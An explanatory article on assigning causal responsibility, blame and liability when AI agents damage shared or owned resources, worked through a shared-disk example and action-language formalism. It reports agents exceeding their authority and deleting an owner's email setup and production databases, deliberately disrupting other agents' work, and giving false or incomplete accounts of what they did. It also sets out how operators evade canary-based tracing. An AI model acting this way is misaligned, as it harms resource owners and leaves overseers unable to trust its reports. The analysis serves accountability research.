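# Deciding who is to blame when AI agents damage shared or owned resources: formal causal and normative accounts

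## Harm, cause, norm and blame

When several AI agents work on the same computers, one can damage something that belongs to another. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, often by running other programs as tools. Lawyers and moral philosophers have argued for centuries about who is to blame for damage when the parties are people. Since the early 2000s, researchers in artificial intelligence and logic have also tried to answer the question formally. They want definitions of cause, rule-breaking and knowledge exact enough that a computer can apply them to a record of events, and that two people who agree on the facts and the rules will reach the same verdict.

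In 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic said that its Claude models had breached three companies, and Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Meta added that Irregular, an outside evaluator, had accidentally given the model internet access by misconfiguring the test. The Indian Express reported in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that legal experts think plaintiffs could sue several companies over one such incident, and that those companies could then bring claims against each other. The experts think even the company whose systems the agent entered might become a defendant. A much smaller accident raises most of the same questions and is easier to analyze.

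### The shared disk

Three agents, A, B and C, work on one disk. B keeps a large dataset there, along with a small index file that records where each entry is stored. The disk also has a scratch folder for temporary files. C runs a tool named "tidy" to put the disk in order. C does not fully understand the tool, which, among other things, moves B's index file into the scratch folder. Later A runs "sweep", which empties that folder and so deletes the index. Every entry of B's dataset is still on the disk, but no program can find any of them, so the dataset is unusable.

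B accuses C of moving a file that C had no right to move. C answers that the file was intact in the scratch folder until A deleted it. A answers that scratch folders are meant to be emptied, and that B should have protected an index that so much depended on. All three can also blame the maker of tidy, whose tool moved a file it should have left alone, or who failed to say in the manual that it would. Each accusation has some merit, but they are about different things. C's defence concerns cause and A's concerns permission, while B is accused of imprudence and the maker of supplying a bad product.

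A fluent is a property of the world whose value can change over time, such as whether the index file is present or whether it is in the scratch folder. A state is a complete account of which fluents are true at one moment. C's run of tidy takes the disk from one state to a second, and A's sweep takes it to a third. The trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions that actually occurred. A norm is a rule that makes an action or a state permitted, forbidden or obligatory for an agent. The trajectory alone does not show whether anyone did wrong, since a log of C's move would look the same if B had agreed to it beforehand.

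### Shared and owned at once

A resource is shared if several agents *can* change it, and it is property if one party *may* decide who changes it. B's index file is both shared and B's property. The machine determines which changes an agent can make, and norms determine which it may make, so an agent might be able to make a change it isn't permitted to make, or be permitted to make one it can't.

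All three agents on the shared disk can damage the file, but only B, who owns it, bears the loss. The other two may not know that there is anything to lose. There would be nobody else to accuse if only B could access the file, and B would have no special standing to complain if the file belonged to no one, like a sentence on a common whiteboard.

In this way, agents can cause damage that none of them intended. C wanted a neat disk and A wanted free space. Tidy alone would have done little harm, because B could have moved the index back, and sweep alone would have removed only rubbish. The loss occurred because sweep followed tidy. By the custom of the disk, A judges from a file's location whether anyone still wants it, and tidy changed the index's location while B still wanted it. B could have locked the index so that only B could move it, which would have made what the other agents could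 do match what they were permitted to do. But locks also have a drawback, since agents often share a disk in order to work on each other's files.

### Four notions in one dispute

The dispute mixes up four notions. A party is causally responsible if something it did or failed to do brought about the outcome. It commits a breach if it violates a norm that applies to it. Its blameworthiness is how far others can fault it for the outcome, given what it believed and how much it would have had to give up to avoid the outcome. It is liable if the law makes it bear the consequences, usually by paying. Usage varies widely. For example, Cranefield and Oren (2026) survey the accountability literature in *Designing for Accountable Agents* and find that the public-administration scholar Melvin Dubnick uses "blameworthiness" to mean having to answer for events because of one's position, as a military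 commander does.

Blame for a particular loss requires a causal claim about that loss. "C's run of tidy broke B's dataset" is such a claim, because it is about one trajectory. It could be false even if "tidy breaks datasets" were true, since that is a general claim about a tool, like "smoking causes cancer". Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, follow the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in calling the general sort type causality and the particular sort actual causality.

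Now suppose the disk has two norms. No agent may move another agent's file without the owner's permission, and any agent may empty the scratch folder at any time.

Under these norms, A caused the loss but is not to blame. The index would still exist without the sweep, but A did what the norms allow and had no reason to expect anything valuable in the folder. Cranefield and Oren note this difference between causal responsibility and blame, and their fictional example of an earthquake rescue illustrates it. A mapping drone falls from the sky on a cold day because its battery check does not account for temperature. The drone probably came from a country with a warm climate. The supervisor's inquiry finds the faulty check, and the remedy is a better battery model for every drone, to which punishing the one that fell would add nothing.

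An agent can also breach a norm without causing any loss. If B had noticed the move and put the index back before A ran sweep, C would have broken the first norm, but the dataset would still work.

C's actual position is harder to judge, because it was a cause and committed a breach, but its blameworthiness depends on what it knew. Dastani and Yazdanpanah adopt three conditions for responsibility from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. The agent must be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; its action must be causally related to the outcome; and it must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Dastani and Yazdanpanah imagine a self-driving car that turns right and hits a pedestrian who was hidden by a building. The car could physically have turned left, but nothing it knew gave it a reason to, and they regard such ignorance as a possible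 excuse. The excuse weakens if the car could have got information about what lay around the corner from another vehicle or a camera on the building. C is in much the same position, because it could have tried tidy on a copy of the disk or asked B first. The easier those precautions were, the weaker its excuse. Measures of blameworthiness quantify this relation.

It is seriously doubtful whether any program can tell right from wrong. Readers who think none can may substitute C's operator for C. Most of the analysis still applies, but the operator's knowledge then matters instead of C's, and the two may be very different.

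It is easy to construct a case in which an agent is to blame without breaching a norm. Suppose the norm against moving other agents' files is removed, and C runs tidy knowing that the move will ruin B's dataset. Whether an agent can be to blame for a harm it did not cause is more contentious. Suppose C runs tidy in order to ruin the dataset, but a disk fault had already destroyed the index an hour before. On Braham and van Hees's conditions, C is not responsible for the loss because the causal condition is not met. C would still be at fault if judged by the harm it expected to do, and that seems the more useful answer for someone deciding whether to let C use the disk again.

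### Liability goes its own way

Courts can hold only people and companies liable. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that sets out how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm from AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce firmly rejects the idea that an AI system could be liable, since it has no legal personality and owes no duties. So the legal case concerns the people who run A, B and C, however badly the agents themselves behaved. Careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. If an employee negligently let C act on the disk, the employer may have to pay, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

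The maker of tidy can be liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains, a claimant has to show that a product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A maker that tested its tool carefully can therefore still owe compensation.

Whether tidy's maker owes anything depends on details that have little to do with the disk. The European Union's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, only natural persons have a right to compensation, and destroyed data are covered only if they were not for professional use. If B's dataset is somebody's catalogue of family photographs, the owner may have a claim under the directive, but a firm that lost its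 customer records would not. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. In England, strict liability mostly covers only tangible products. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to extend it to software and AI systems. Tidy's maker could therefore be liable for a loss in France but not for the same loss in England, although whether tidy caused the loss does not depend on the country.

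Contracts can also shift liability before any harm occurs. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes one large AI provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops defendants that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. The Indian Express notes that they may still argue that their own conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share responsibility. Courts must then decide what caused the injury and how to divide the blame, which are the questions where formal accounts have most to offer.

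### Where the formal work comes from

One source is the study of reasoning about action in AI. A planning program has to work out what will be true after an action, including what the action leaves unchanged. Researchers designed action languages for this purpose. These are formal languages for stating what actions do. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) reviews one of them, B, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1998. B has laws for the effects of actions and separate laws for how fluents depend on each other. Such languages suit shared resources well. For example, *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010) uses C+, a relative of B, to specify a protocol by which agents share a resource. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) applies similar laws to harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI agent and connects it to its tools. It assumes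 that exactly one action occurs at each step. This assumption fits the shared disk, where A acted after C, but would not fit two agents writing to one file at the same instant.

Structural causal models belong to a separate line of work. Judea Pearl, Halpern and others represent a situation as variables and equations, then set a variable to a value it did not have and recompute the rest. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern used such models to define degrees of responsibility and blame. Dastani and Yazdanpanah object that these models treat an action as a bare event and leave out why the agent chose it. Dastani helped to develop a rival approach, so he is not neutral, but the objection seems right, though limited. Whether or not C knew what tidy would do, the events on the disk and the equations that describe them are the same, so knowledge has to be represented separately. *Action Languages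 Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) combines the two lines of work, with a definition of actual cause for action languages and a program that computes it.

Deontic logic, which Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951, deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, while logics of agency deal with what an agent or a group can bring about whatever the others do. In 2013 Nils Bulling and Dastani used this idea of ability to give a definition under which a group is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred, the group could have prevented it whatever everyone else did, and no smaller group within it could have. Suppose that on the shared disk only C can run tidy and only A can run sweep, while B can store a spare index elsewhere. Each of the three could then have saved the dataset alone, so each is responsible under the definition. That answer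 is defensible, but it doesn't settle the quarrel, because the definition leaves out who had permission and who knew what.

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, has been applied to awkward cases far more often than any of these. Its usual test of cause, the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, English law also recognises "material contribution to damage", for cases in which several wrongdoers contribute to a harm that would have occurred anyway, so that no single contribution passes the but-for test. The partial defence of contributory negligence reduces what a careless victim can recover, and a defendant would probably cite B's unguarded index under it.

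### The order of the judgment

Philosophers use the name "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of assigning responsibility to individuals when many of them contributed to an outcome. Dastani and Yazdanpanah, again following Braham and van Hees, say that a method for solving it has to capture causal contribution, norms and knowledge. Adding the work that comes before and after gives a workable order:

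1. Establish the facts: which agent ran which tool, when, and whose file it was.
2. Describe the system, meaning what each action does and which fluents depend on which others. Nobody touched B's dataset directly, so a description that omits its dependence on the index will find no harm to explain. (The formal model does this with causal and static laws.)
3. Find the cause. This has to wait for the description, because "would the index have survived if C had not run tidy?" asks about a trajectory that never occurred, and no log contains it.
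4. Test for a breach by comparing each agent's actions and omissions with the norms that applied to it at the time.
5. Judge knowledge: what each agent believed, what it could have found out, and at what cost.
6. Divide the blame among the agents that remain.
7. Check the verdict, for example by altering a doubtful fact and seeing whether the answer changes.

Such a verdict is one part of holding somebody to account. Cranefield and Oren adopt a scheme in which an agent first reports on its conduct, then debates the report with whoever demanded it, and finally receives a judgment. The debate can reopen earlier steps. If C said that B had given it permission to reorganise the disk, for example, the investigators would have to go back to the records. The norms also guide the search for facts from the start. The file's owner matters only because a norm mentions owners, and without that norm nobody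 would have thought to record who owned the file.

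## Establishing who acted, on whose property

For the shared disk, investigators have to establish which agent took each action and in what order, who owned the index, and who each agent's principal was (the person or firm it acted for). They also need to know which permissions were in force at the time of the move, since B might have agreed to it and later withdrawn its agreement.

An ordinary computer records only some of this. The file system stores an account as the owner of each file, so if all three agents run under one account, the index belongs to that account. The operating system also stores permissions for each account, but B's agreement with C might exist only in a chat message. Most systems don't record who moved a file unless somebody switched on auditing beforehand.

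### Evidence that agents damage what others own

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine and storage, an email account, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Its owner was the person who set it up and could change its permissions. Anyone else who dealt with it was a non-owner, and the company that supplied its language model was the provider.

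One of the researchers, Natalie, gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris, and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for other ways and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" solution. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash double-checked. Ash then deleted its email setup, which left it unable to use its mail, and announced that it had reset the account. Chris had to reinstall everything by hand. He also found the secret email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

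Ash destroyed the software on its own machine that connected it to the mail provider's servers. Shapira and colleagues describe this as wiping the mail server, but the provider's servers were unaffected. The software belonged to Chris, so Natalie's approval did not authorize Ash to destroy it. Someone who read only the conversation between Natalie and Ash would find a request, a warning and two confirmations, and might well conclude that Ash had permission.

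An agent outside the experiment wrongly put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, claiming that Ash had accessed and deleted Natalie's password without authorization. Natalie had given Ash the password, and Ash had failed to delete it. The charge also left out the only real loss, which was Chris's.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the owner and the provider both shape an agent's behaviour. They say they do not know who is responsible when an agent's obedience to its owner conflicts with a secret it is keeping for somebody else. Another agent, Jarvis, gave a non-owner emails containing its owner's bank account number. They leave open whether the person who asked for the emails is responsible, or whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards. They use "responsibility" only for people and institutions. Their study shows that such failures occur, but not how often, because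 the participants were trying to cause them.

*CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do damage while carrying out ordinary requests. Each test starts an "incumbent" task that does useful work and occupies a resource, then gives an agent a request that needs the same resource. In the paper's opening example, an agent that has to install a package finds the disk full, so it clears the Downloads folder and deletes a large file that another agent has just finished downloading. This closely resembles A's sweep. The benchmark has 268 cases covering 55 types of resource, from lock files and GPU memory to meeting rooms. It includes a case only if the requested task succeeded when the resource was free, ran into trouble while the incumbent held it, and succeeded again once the incumbent released it. This excludes cases in which the requested task was simply broken.

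They tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max, through three harnesses, in 30 combinations of model and harness. The agent was always technically able to stop the incumbent, but it could not infer from this who owned the incumbent or whether it was allowed to disrupt it.

To separate deliberate interference from accidental damage, Xie and colleagues measured the outcome and the agent's conduct independently. For the outcome, automatic checks tested whether the requested task had succeeded and whether the incumbent had stopped working properly. Both were true in 44.5% of runs, ranging from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in the Claude Code harness. For conduct, another AI model read the complete record of each run and looked for an intentional act against the incumbent's resource, citing its evidence. It found one in 57.1% of runs. The researchers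 checked 50 of its judgments by hand and put its accuracy at 98%.

Subtracting one rate from the other does not give the number of accidents, because some agents interfered on purpose but failed to dislodge the incumbent, or dislodged it and still didn't finish their own task. In other runs the incumbent failed although the auditing model detected no deliberate act. Such accidents seem to have been common for Qwen3.7-Flash in Claude Code when the conflict was over a limited quota. It completed its task and dislodged the incumbent in 50.0% of those runs, but the auditing model detected deliberate interference in only 21.1%, though the two percentages do not cover exactly the same runs. C's run of tidy would probably also count as accidental, because C never aimed at the index.

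Not noticing that a resource was in use is a weak excuse in most of these runs, because agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of them. They interfered in 68.5% of the runs in which they had recognized it. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work, the rate of completed takeovers fell by only about 6 percentage points. The rate rose by about 6 points when the researchers instead told agents that they were authorized to stop local processes. An agent with that authorization arguably breaks no norm by stopping a process, but the benchmark counts the damage the same way.

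Every test contains a conflict by design, so these rates do not estimate how often agents do damage in practice. The authors call the benchmark a stress test. They also ran most combinations of case and condition only once.

### A deletion with two explanations

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. According to WIXX's summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

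Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that a person or program acts under), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. It added that the event affected one service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that users configure which actions Kiro can take, and that by default Kiro asks for authorization before taking any.

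This dispute is unusual because Amazon both supplied the tool and used it. Amazon blamed itself as the user. That is understandable because it sells Kiro to others, but this commercial interest doesn't make its explanation false.

Both explanations could be true. In its rebuttal, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did delete it, a narrower role would have prevented the deletion, and a smaller change by Kiro would have done no harm even with the broad role. Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the same problem has no bearing on what Kiro did that day.

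To settle most of the matter, investigators would need records of what the engineers asked Kiro to do, who set up the role and what they meant it to allow, which commands Kiro ran, and whether it asked for authorization first. Amazon's rebuttal contains none of these. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, say that Kiro did not seek approval, and argue that the engineer took the blame for something no human could have interrupted. They rely on secondary reports, though, and if Kiro did ask and an engineer said yes, most of their argument fails. If somebody had switched off the request for authorization, investigators should ask who did so and why.

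A better-known deletion in July 2025 led to no such dispute. The coding company Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate live databases from development ones. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and an investigation.

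The Replit case is more useful as a warning about relying on an agent's testimony. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he recovered it anyway. Medsker and Virmani say that the agent lied. Fortune reports that Lemkin allowed that it might not have known about the recovery options, and its false answer fits either explanation. An agent's confession is little better as evidence, because the agent writes it afterwards, at somebody's request. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, posting as lifeof_jer, said that when asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

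Agents also leave out relevant facts when nobody asks about them. Xie and colleagues examined runs in which an agent had deliberately and successfully displaced the incumbent. In 31.9% of these runs, the agent reported success in its final answer but mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. Medsker and Virmani rightly conclude that investigators need logs of the actual tool calls, made at the time of execution.

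### Which agent did it, and for whom

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes causal attribution, which establishes which agent caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which establishes who authorised the agent's action. Investigators can establish one without the other. They might know which process on the shared disk ran tidy but not whose it was, or know that it belonged to C's operator but not which of the operator's ten agents it was.

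Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which causal attribution fails. In the simplest, the record is incomplete or fragmented. Suppose tidy does not log the files it moves. Investigators would find that the index existed in the morning and that A deleted it from the scratch folder in the afternoon. With no sign of C, they would blame A, or perhaps B for keeping an important file there. Reid and colleagues recommend logging every agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, with a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. Identifying only the model would not be enough, since A and C might run on the same one.

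When the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation has its own log, and it may be impossible to combine them. Reid and colleagues propose that the organisations share a system of identities and that each one cryptographically sign the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the signer to that version of events, though it doesn't prove that the actions happened. A tamper-evident log, like the one in the AUDITA system, would also let the other organisations verify that nobody had changed the record later.

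Attribution can fail even with a complete record, because the decisive step is hard to identify. Tidy might log 40,000 moves, only one of which concerns a small file with an inconspicuous name, and B might not query its dataset for another week. Better record-keeping seems unlikely to solve this problem, though Reid and colleagues think it would solve both this and the problem of missing records. A longer log could easily make the search harder. The investigators don't know that the dataset depends on that small file, and they can't learn this from a log of moves and deletions, however detailed.

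Sometimes no single step is decisive. For example, twenty agents might each leave a reasonable quantity of temporary files on the disk until it is full and B's next write fails. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. In their view, the harm can be attributed only to the participating agents together, which leaves open how to divide the blame among them. They suggest that organisations decide in advance which people will answer for which parts of a system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a single culprit.

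Principal attribution fails for more mundane reasons. Several principals may share one account, an agent may serve several people without recording whom each task was for, or nobody may have linked the agent's identifier to an accountable person. If A and C both ran under an account called "maintenance", the log would show that "maintenance" moved the index and then deleted it, and two agents, one of which did nothing wrong, would look like one careless agent. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards exist for fixing these problems, and that organisations should give agents their own identities instead of letting them use a person's credentials.

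"Who authorised it?" can also be ambiguous. Natalie told Ash to reset the email account, but only Chris had the authority to allow it. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Reid and colleagues warn that agents based on language models are particularly susceptible to this, because developers don't generally train the models to question the authority behind an instruction. Investigators should therefore record who gave the instruction separately from who was entitled to give it.

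### Tracing an agent through its model

A victim outside the organisation that runs an agent usually can't see any of these logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the victim sees what the agent does but not who runs it. The vendor that hosts the agent's language model has logs linked to customer accounts, but doesn't know which of its many sessions did the damage. During the 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

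Chocron and colleagues propose to plant recognizable signals, which they call canaries, in material that the agent will read. The model has to process that material, so the signals end up in the vendor's logs. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, draws up a list of *n* possible signals, secretly picks *k* of them at random and puts those in the agent's way.
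2. It notes when the agent reads them.
3. It sends the *k* signals and a narrow time window to the vendors that might be hosting the model.
4. Each vendor searches its own logs and returns the sessions that contain at least *m* of the *k* signals, along with their accounts.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, one signal is enough, and it can be an exact string such as a made-up reference number. In the tests, the vendor recovered every such string that reached the model. Some didn't reach it because agents often strip or summarize web pages before passing them to the model.

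An operator trying to hide can rewrite everything the agent reads, which destroys exact strings. For this case, Chocron and colleagues use properties of meaning or style, such as a caller's emotional state or the layout of a page. Each is common by itself, but a particular combination within a few minutes is uncommon. They choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so removing them makes it perform worse. They tested this on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, with the following results for *k* = 5.

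| Setting | *m* | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Innocent sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the list of *n* possible signals, but not which *k* the authority picked, and rewrites each one it finds. This works very well in conversations, where a signal may appear in only one message. Using more signals makes evasion harder. With nine, the vendor still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting, which also removed over a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages. To be certain of escaping detection, the operator would have to suppress *n* − *m* + 1 signals, or 28 of the 30 in the conversation tests, where *m*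 = 3.

The last column matters most for blame. If 10,000 conversations are in progress during the time window, a rate of 1.5% means that about 150 unrelated conversations match along with the one responsible. A stricter setting (*k* = 9, *m* = 6) cuts that to about 20, but finds only 79.0% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a list of candidates for someone to review. The numbers for web pages and hacking exercises may also somewhat overstate performance, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and the study did not control for length.

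The method cannot trace an agent that runs on its operator's own hardware, because no vendor then has a log. It also works best on an agent that is still active, because the authority has to predict what the agent will read next. If C had tidied the disk once and then stopped, B could not plant a new signal for it. But Chocron and colleagues count any long enough string as a usable signal if it is unique within the time window, and such a string might already be on the disk. If B had given its index an unusual enough name, and C's model had read that name in a directory listing, C's vendor could search its logs for the name afterwards, for as long as it kept them.

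## Describing the shared system with causal and static laws

Even a complete record of what tidy and sweep did on the shared disk wouldn't mention B's dataset, because neither tool touched it. To show how deleting an index ruined the dataset, the investigators need a description of how the disk works that is precise enough for anyone to calculate what each action changed. An action description in the language B provides this through a short list of laws that define every state the disk can be in and every way an action can take it from one state to another.

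### The laws of the disk

Three fluents are enough. *Present* is true if the index exists somewhere on the disk, *scratch* is true if it is in the scratch folder, and *usable* is true if programs can use B's dataset. A literal is a fluent or its negation, so ¬*present* means that the index is gone. For simplicity, assume that programs can find the index wherever it is on the disk, so that moving it does no harm by itself. The description then has four laws:

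```
tidy causes scratch if present
sweep causes ¬present if scratch
¬scratch if ¬present
¬usable if ¬present
```

The laws containing "causes" are causal laws, which Gelfond and Lifschitz call dynamic laws in *Action Languages*. The condition after "if" applies to the state before the action, and the effect holds in the state after it. The other two are static laws, whose two sides describe the same state. Under these laws, an index that doesn't exist isn't in the scratch folder, and a dataset without its index is unusable.

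A static law in B works like a one-way rule of inference. We may infer ¬*usable* from ¬*present*, but not *present* from *usable*, even though no state of the disk combines a usable dataset with a missing index. If the inference ran both ways, an action that made the dataset usable would also restore the deleted index.

The list has no law stating that the index still exists after tidy runs, or that sweep leaves files outside the scratch folder alone. B doesn't need one, because anything that no law changes stays as it was. Logicians call this principle inertia. Without it, a disk with 100,000 files would need a separate law for every tool and every file that the tool leaves alone. This is the frame problem, which troubled early researchers on reasoning about action.

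An executability condition determines when an action can occur. The 1998 version of B has no separate statement for this, but the version in *Answer Set Planning* does. In its example, an agent can open a suitcase latch only while holding the right key. The modeller has to decide whether an obstacle blocks the action or only its effect. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, illustrate this with the action "delete file F" when F does not exist. The modeller can treat the action as impossible in that state, or as possible but without effect.

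If B had locked the index, the same choice would arise for tidy. If tidy stops with an error before it moves anything, "tidy can occur only if the index is unlocked" is an executability condition. If it skips the locked file and moves the rest, "unlocked" is one of the conditions of the causal law. An investigator who chose the wrong version might dismiss a genuine log entry as impossible. In the actual example nothing was locked, and both tools can always run. Executability concerns only what an agent *can* do, so an action that B never permitted is still executable.

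### Calculating the two transitions

Three fluents can combine in eight ways. The static laws require the other two fluents to be false when the index is gone, which rules out three combinations and leaves the disk with five possible states.

To define what follows an action, Gelfond and Lifschitz first define closure. A set of literals is closed under the static laws if, whenever it contains the conditions of a static law, it also contains that law's conclusion. Write Cn(*X*) for the smallest closed set that contains *X*. Write E(*a*, *s*) for the direct effects of action *a* in state *s*, meaning the effects in all of *a*'s causal laws whose conditions hold in *s*. A state *s′* is then a possible successor of *s* if

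*s′* = Cn( E(*a*, *s*) ∪ (*s* ∩ *s′*) ).

The part *s* ∩ *s′* represents inertia: it contains the facts that are true both before and after. Since *s′* is on both sides of the equation, one can't compute it directly, so one guesses a state and checks whether it satisfies the equation. The equation fails if the guess contains a fact that is neither a direct effect, nor left over from before, nor inferable by a static law.

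Before C acts, the disk is in the state *s*₀ = {*present*, ¬*scratch*, *usable*}. The condition of tidy's law holds, so the direct effect is {*scratch*}. To check whether *s*₁ = {*present*, *scratch*, *usable*} is the next state, we take what it shares with *s*₀, which is *present* and *usable*, and add the direct effect. No static law adds anything, so the result is *s*₁ again and it passes the check. In the only other state with the index in the scratch folder, the dataset is unusable. That state fails the check because nothing would have made the dataset unusable.

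A now runs sweep in *s*₁. The index is in the scratch folder, so the direct effect is {¬*present*}. The candidate next state is *s*₂ = {¬*present*, ¬*scratch*, ¬*usable*}. It shares no literal with *s*₁, so nothing persists, and the right-hand side is Cn({¬*present*}). The static laws add ¬*scratch* and ¬*usable*, which gives *s*₂. No other candidate needs checking, because *s*₂ is the only state without an index.

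| State | present | scratch | usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀, at the start | true | false | true |
| *s*₁, after tidy | true | true | true |
| *s*₂, after sweep | false | false | false |

Sweep has one causal law, which mentions the index and the scratch folder but not the dataset. The damage to B's property is an indirect effect because it follows from a direct effect by a static law.

With the static law, someone who knows that B's dataset depends on the index writes this down once, and the law also covers tools added later. The modeller could get the same table by writing "sweep causes ¬usable if scratch" instead, but every other action that can remove the index would then need its own law about the dataset, and whoever described a new cleaning tool would have to know that B's dataset exists.

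Investigators of computer systems often encounter indirect effects. *Action-Centered Information Retrieval* (Balduccini and LeBlanc, 2019) describes someone searching system logs to find out whether a computer lost its network connection. The relevant entry records that a router restarted but doesn't mention the computer, so a search for matching words would miss it. If the computer reaches the router through other devices, the investigator has to trace the loss of connection from one device to the next.

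### Would restoring the index repair the dataset?

Suppose B finds an old copy of the index and puts it back, an action with the law "restore causes present". Under the four laws above, the dataset stays unusable, although one would expect it to work again. The direct effect is *present*, but ¬*usable* persists by inertia because the static law covers only how the dataset becomes unusable, and no law makes it usable again.

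The same thing happens in a standard example, a spring-loaded suitcase that opens when both of its latches are up. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1998) wrote one static law for it, "open if both latches are up", and otherwise let "open" keep its value by inertia, so the suitcase stays open if somebody then pushes a latch down. *Yet Another Modular Action Language* (Gelfond and Inclezan, 2009) instead treats "open" as a defined fluent, which is true if one of its defining conditions holds and false otherwise. A defined fluent has no inertia, so pushing a latch down closes the suitcase.

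Both versions are logically sound. Pushing down the latch of a real suitcase whose lid has sprung open doesn't close the lid, so inertia seems the better choice for the suitcase. Inertia is the worse choice for B's dataset, because every entry is still on the disk and programs only need the index to find them. The modeller should define *usable* by *present*, which in B takes one more static law, "usable if present". Both transitions in the table stay the same, and restoring the index now repairs the dataset. However, if B's software had overwritten old entries because the index was missing, the dataset would stay broken after the index was restored, and inertia would be the right choice.

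The choice between a defined and an inertial fluent depends on how B's software works, and it affects how much B has lost. With a defined fluent, B loses the use of the dataset from the sweep until somebody restores the index. With an inertial fluent, the loss is permanent unless some other action repairs it. "Usable if present" is also a strong claim, since a dataset may need much more than an index to be usable. A more careful model would use "usable if present and intact", where *intact* means that the entries are undamaged, and would add a law making the dataset unusable when they are damaged.

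### Tools that run together, on a trigger or unpredictably

On the shared disk, A acted after C, but agents can also act at the same time. To represent this, Gelfond and Lifschitz's *The Common Core of Action Languages B and C* treats an action as a choice of which elementary actions occur during a step. The direct effects are the combined effects of those elementary actions, and every condition still refers to the state before the step.

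If C and A run their tools simultaneously in *s*₀, the index ends up in the scratch folder and survives, because it wasn't there when the step began and so the condition of sweep's law fails. On a real disk, its survival would depend on whether sweep got to the folder before or after tidy moved the file. If the two tools run together in *s*₁, where the index is already in the scratch folder, tidy has the effect *scratch* and sweep has the effect ¬*present*, from which a static law yields ¬*scratch*. No state contains both *scratch* and ¬*scratch*, so there is no successor, and in the model the two tools cannot run together in *s*₁. This is an artefact of tidy's carelessly written law, which applies even when the index is already in the folder and tidy has nothing to do. Adding ¬*scratch* to the law's conditions removes the problem.

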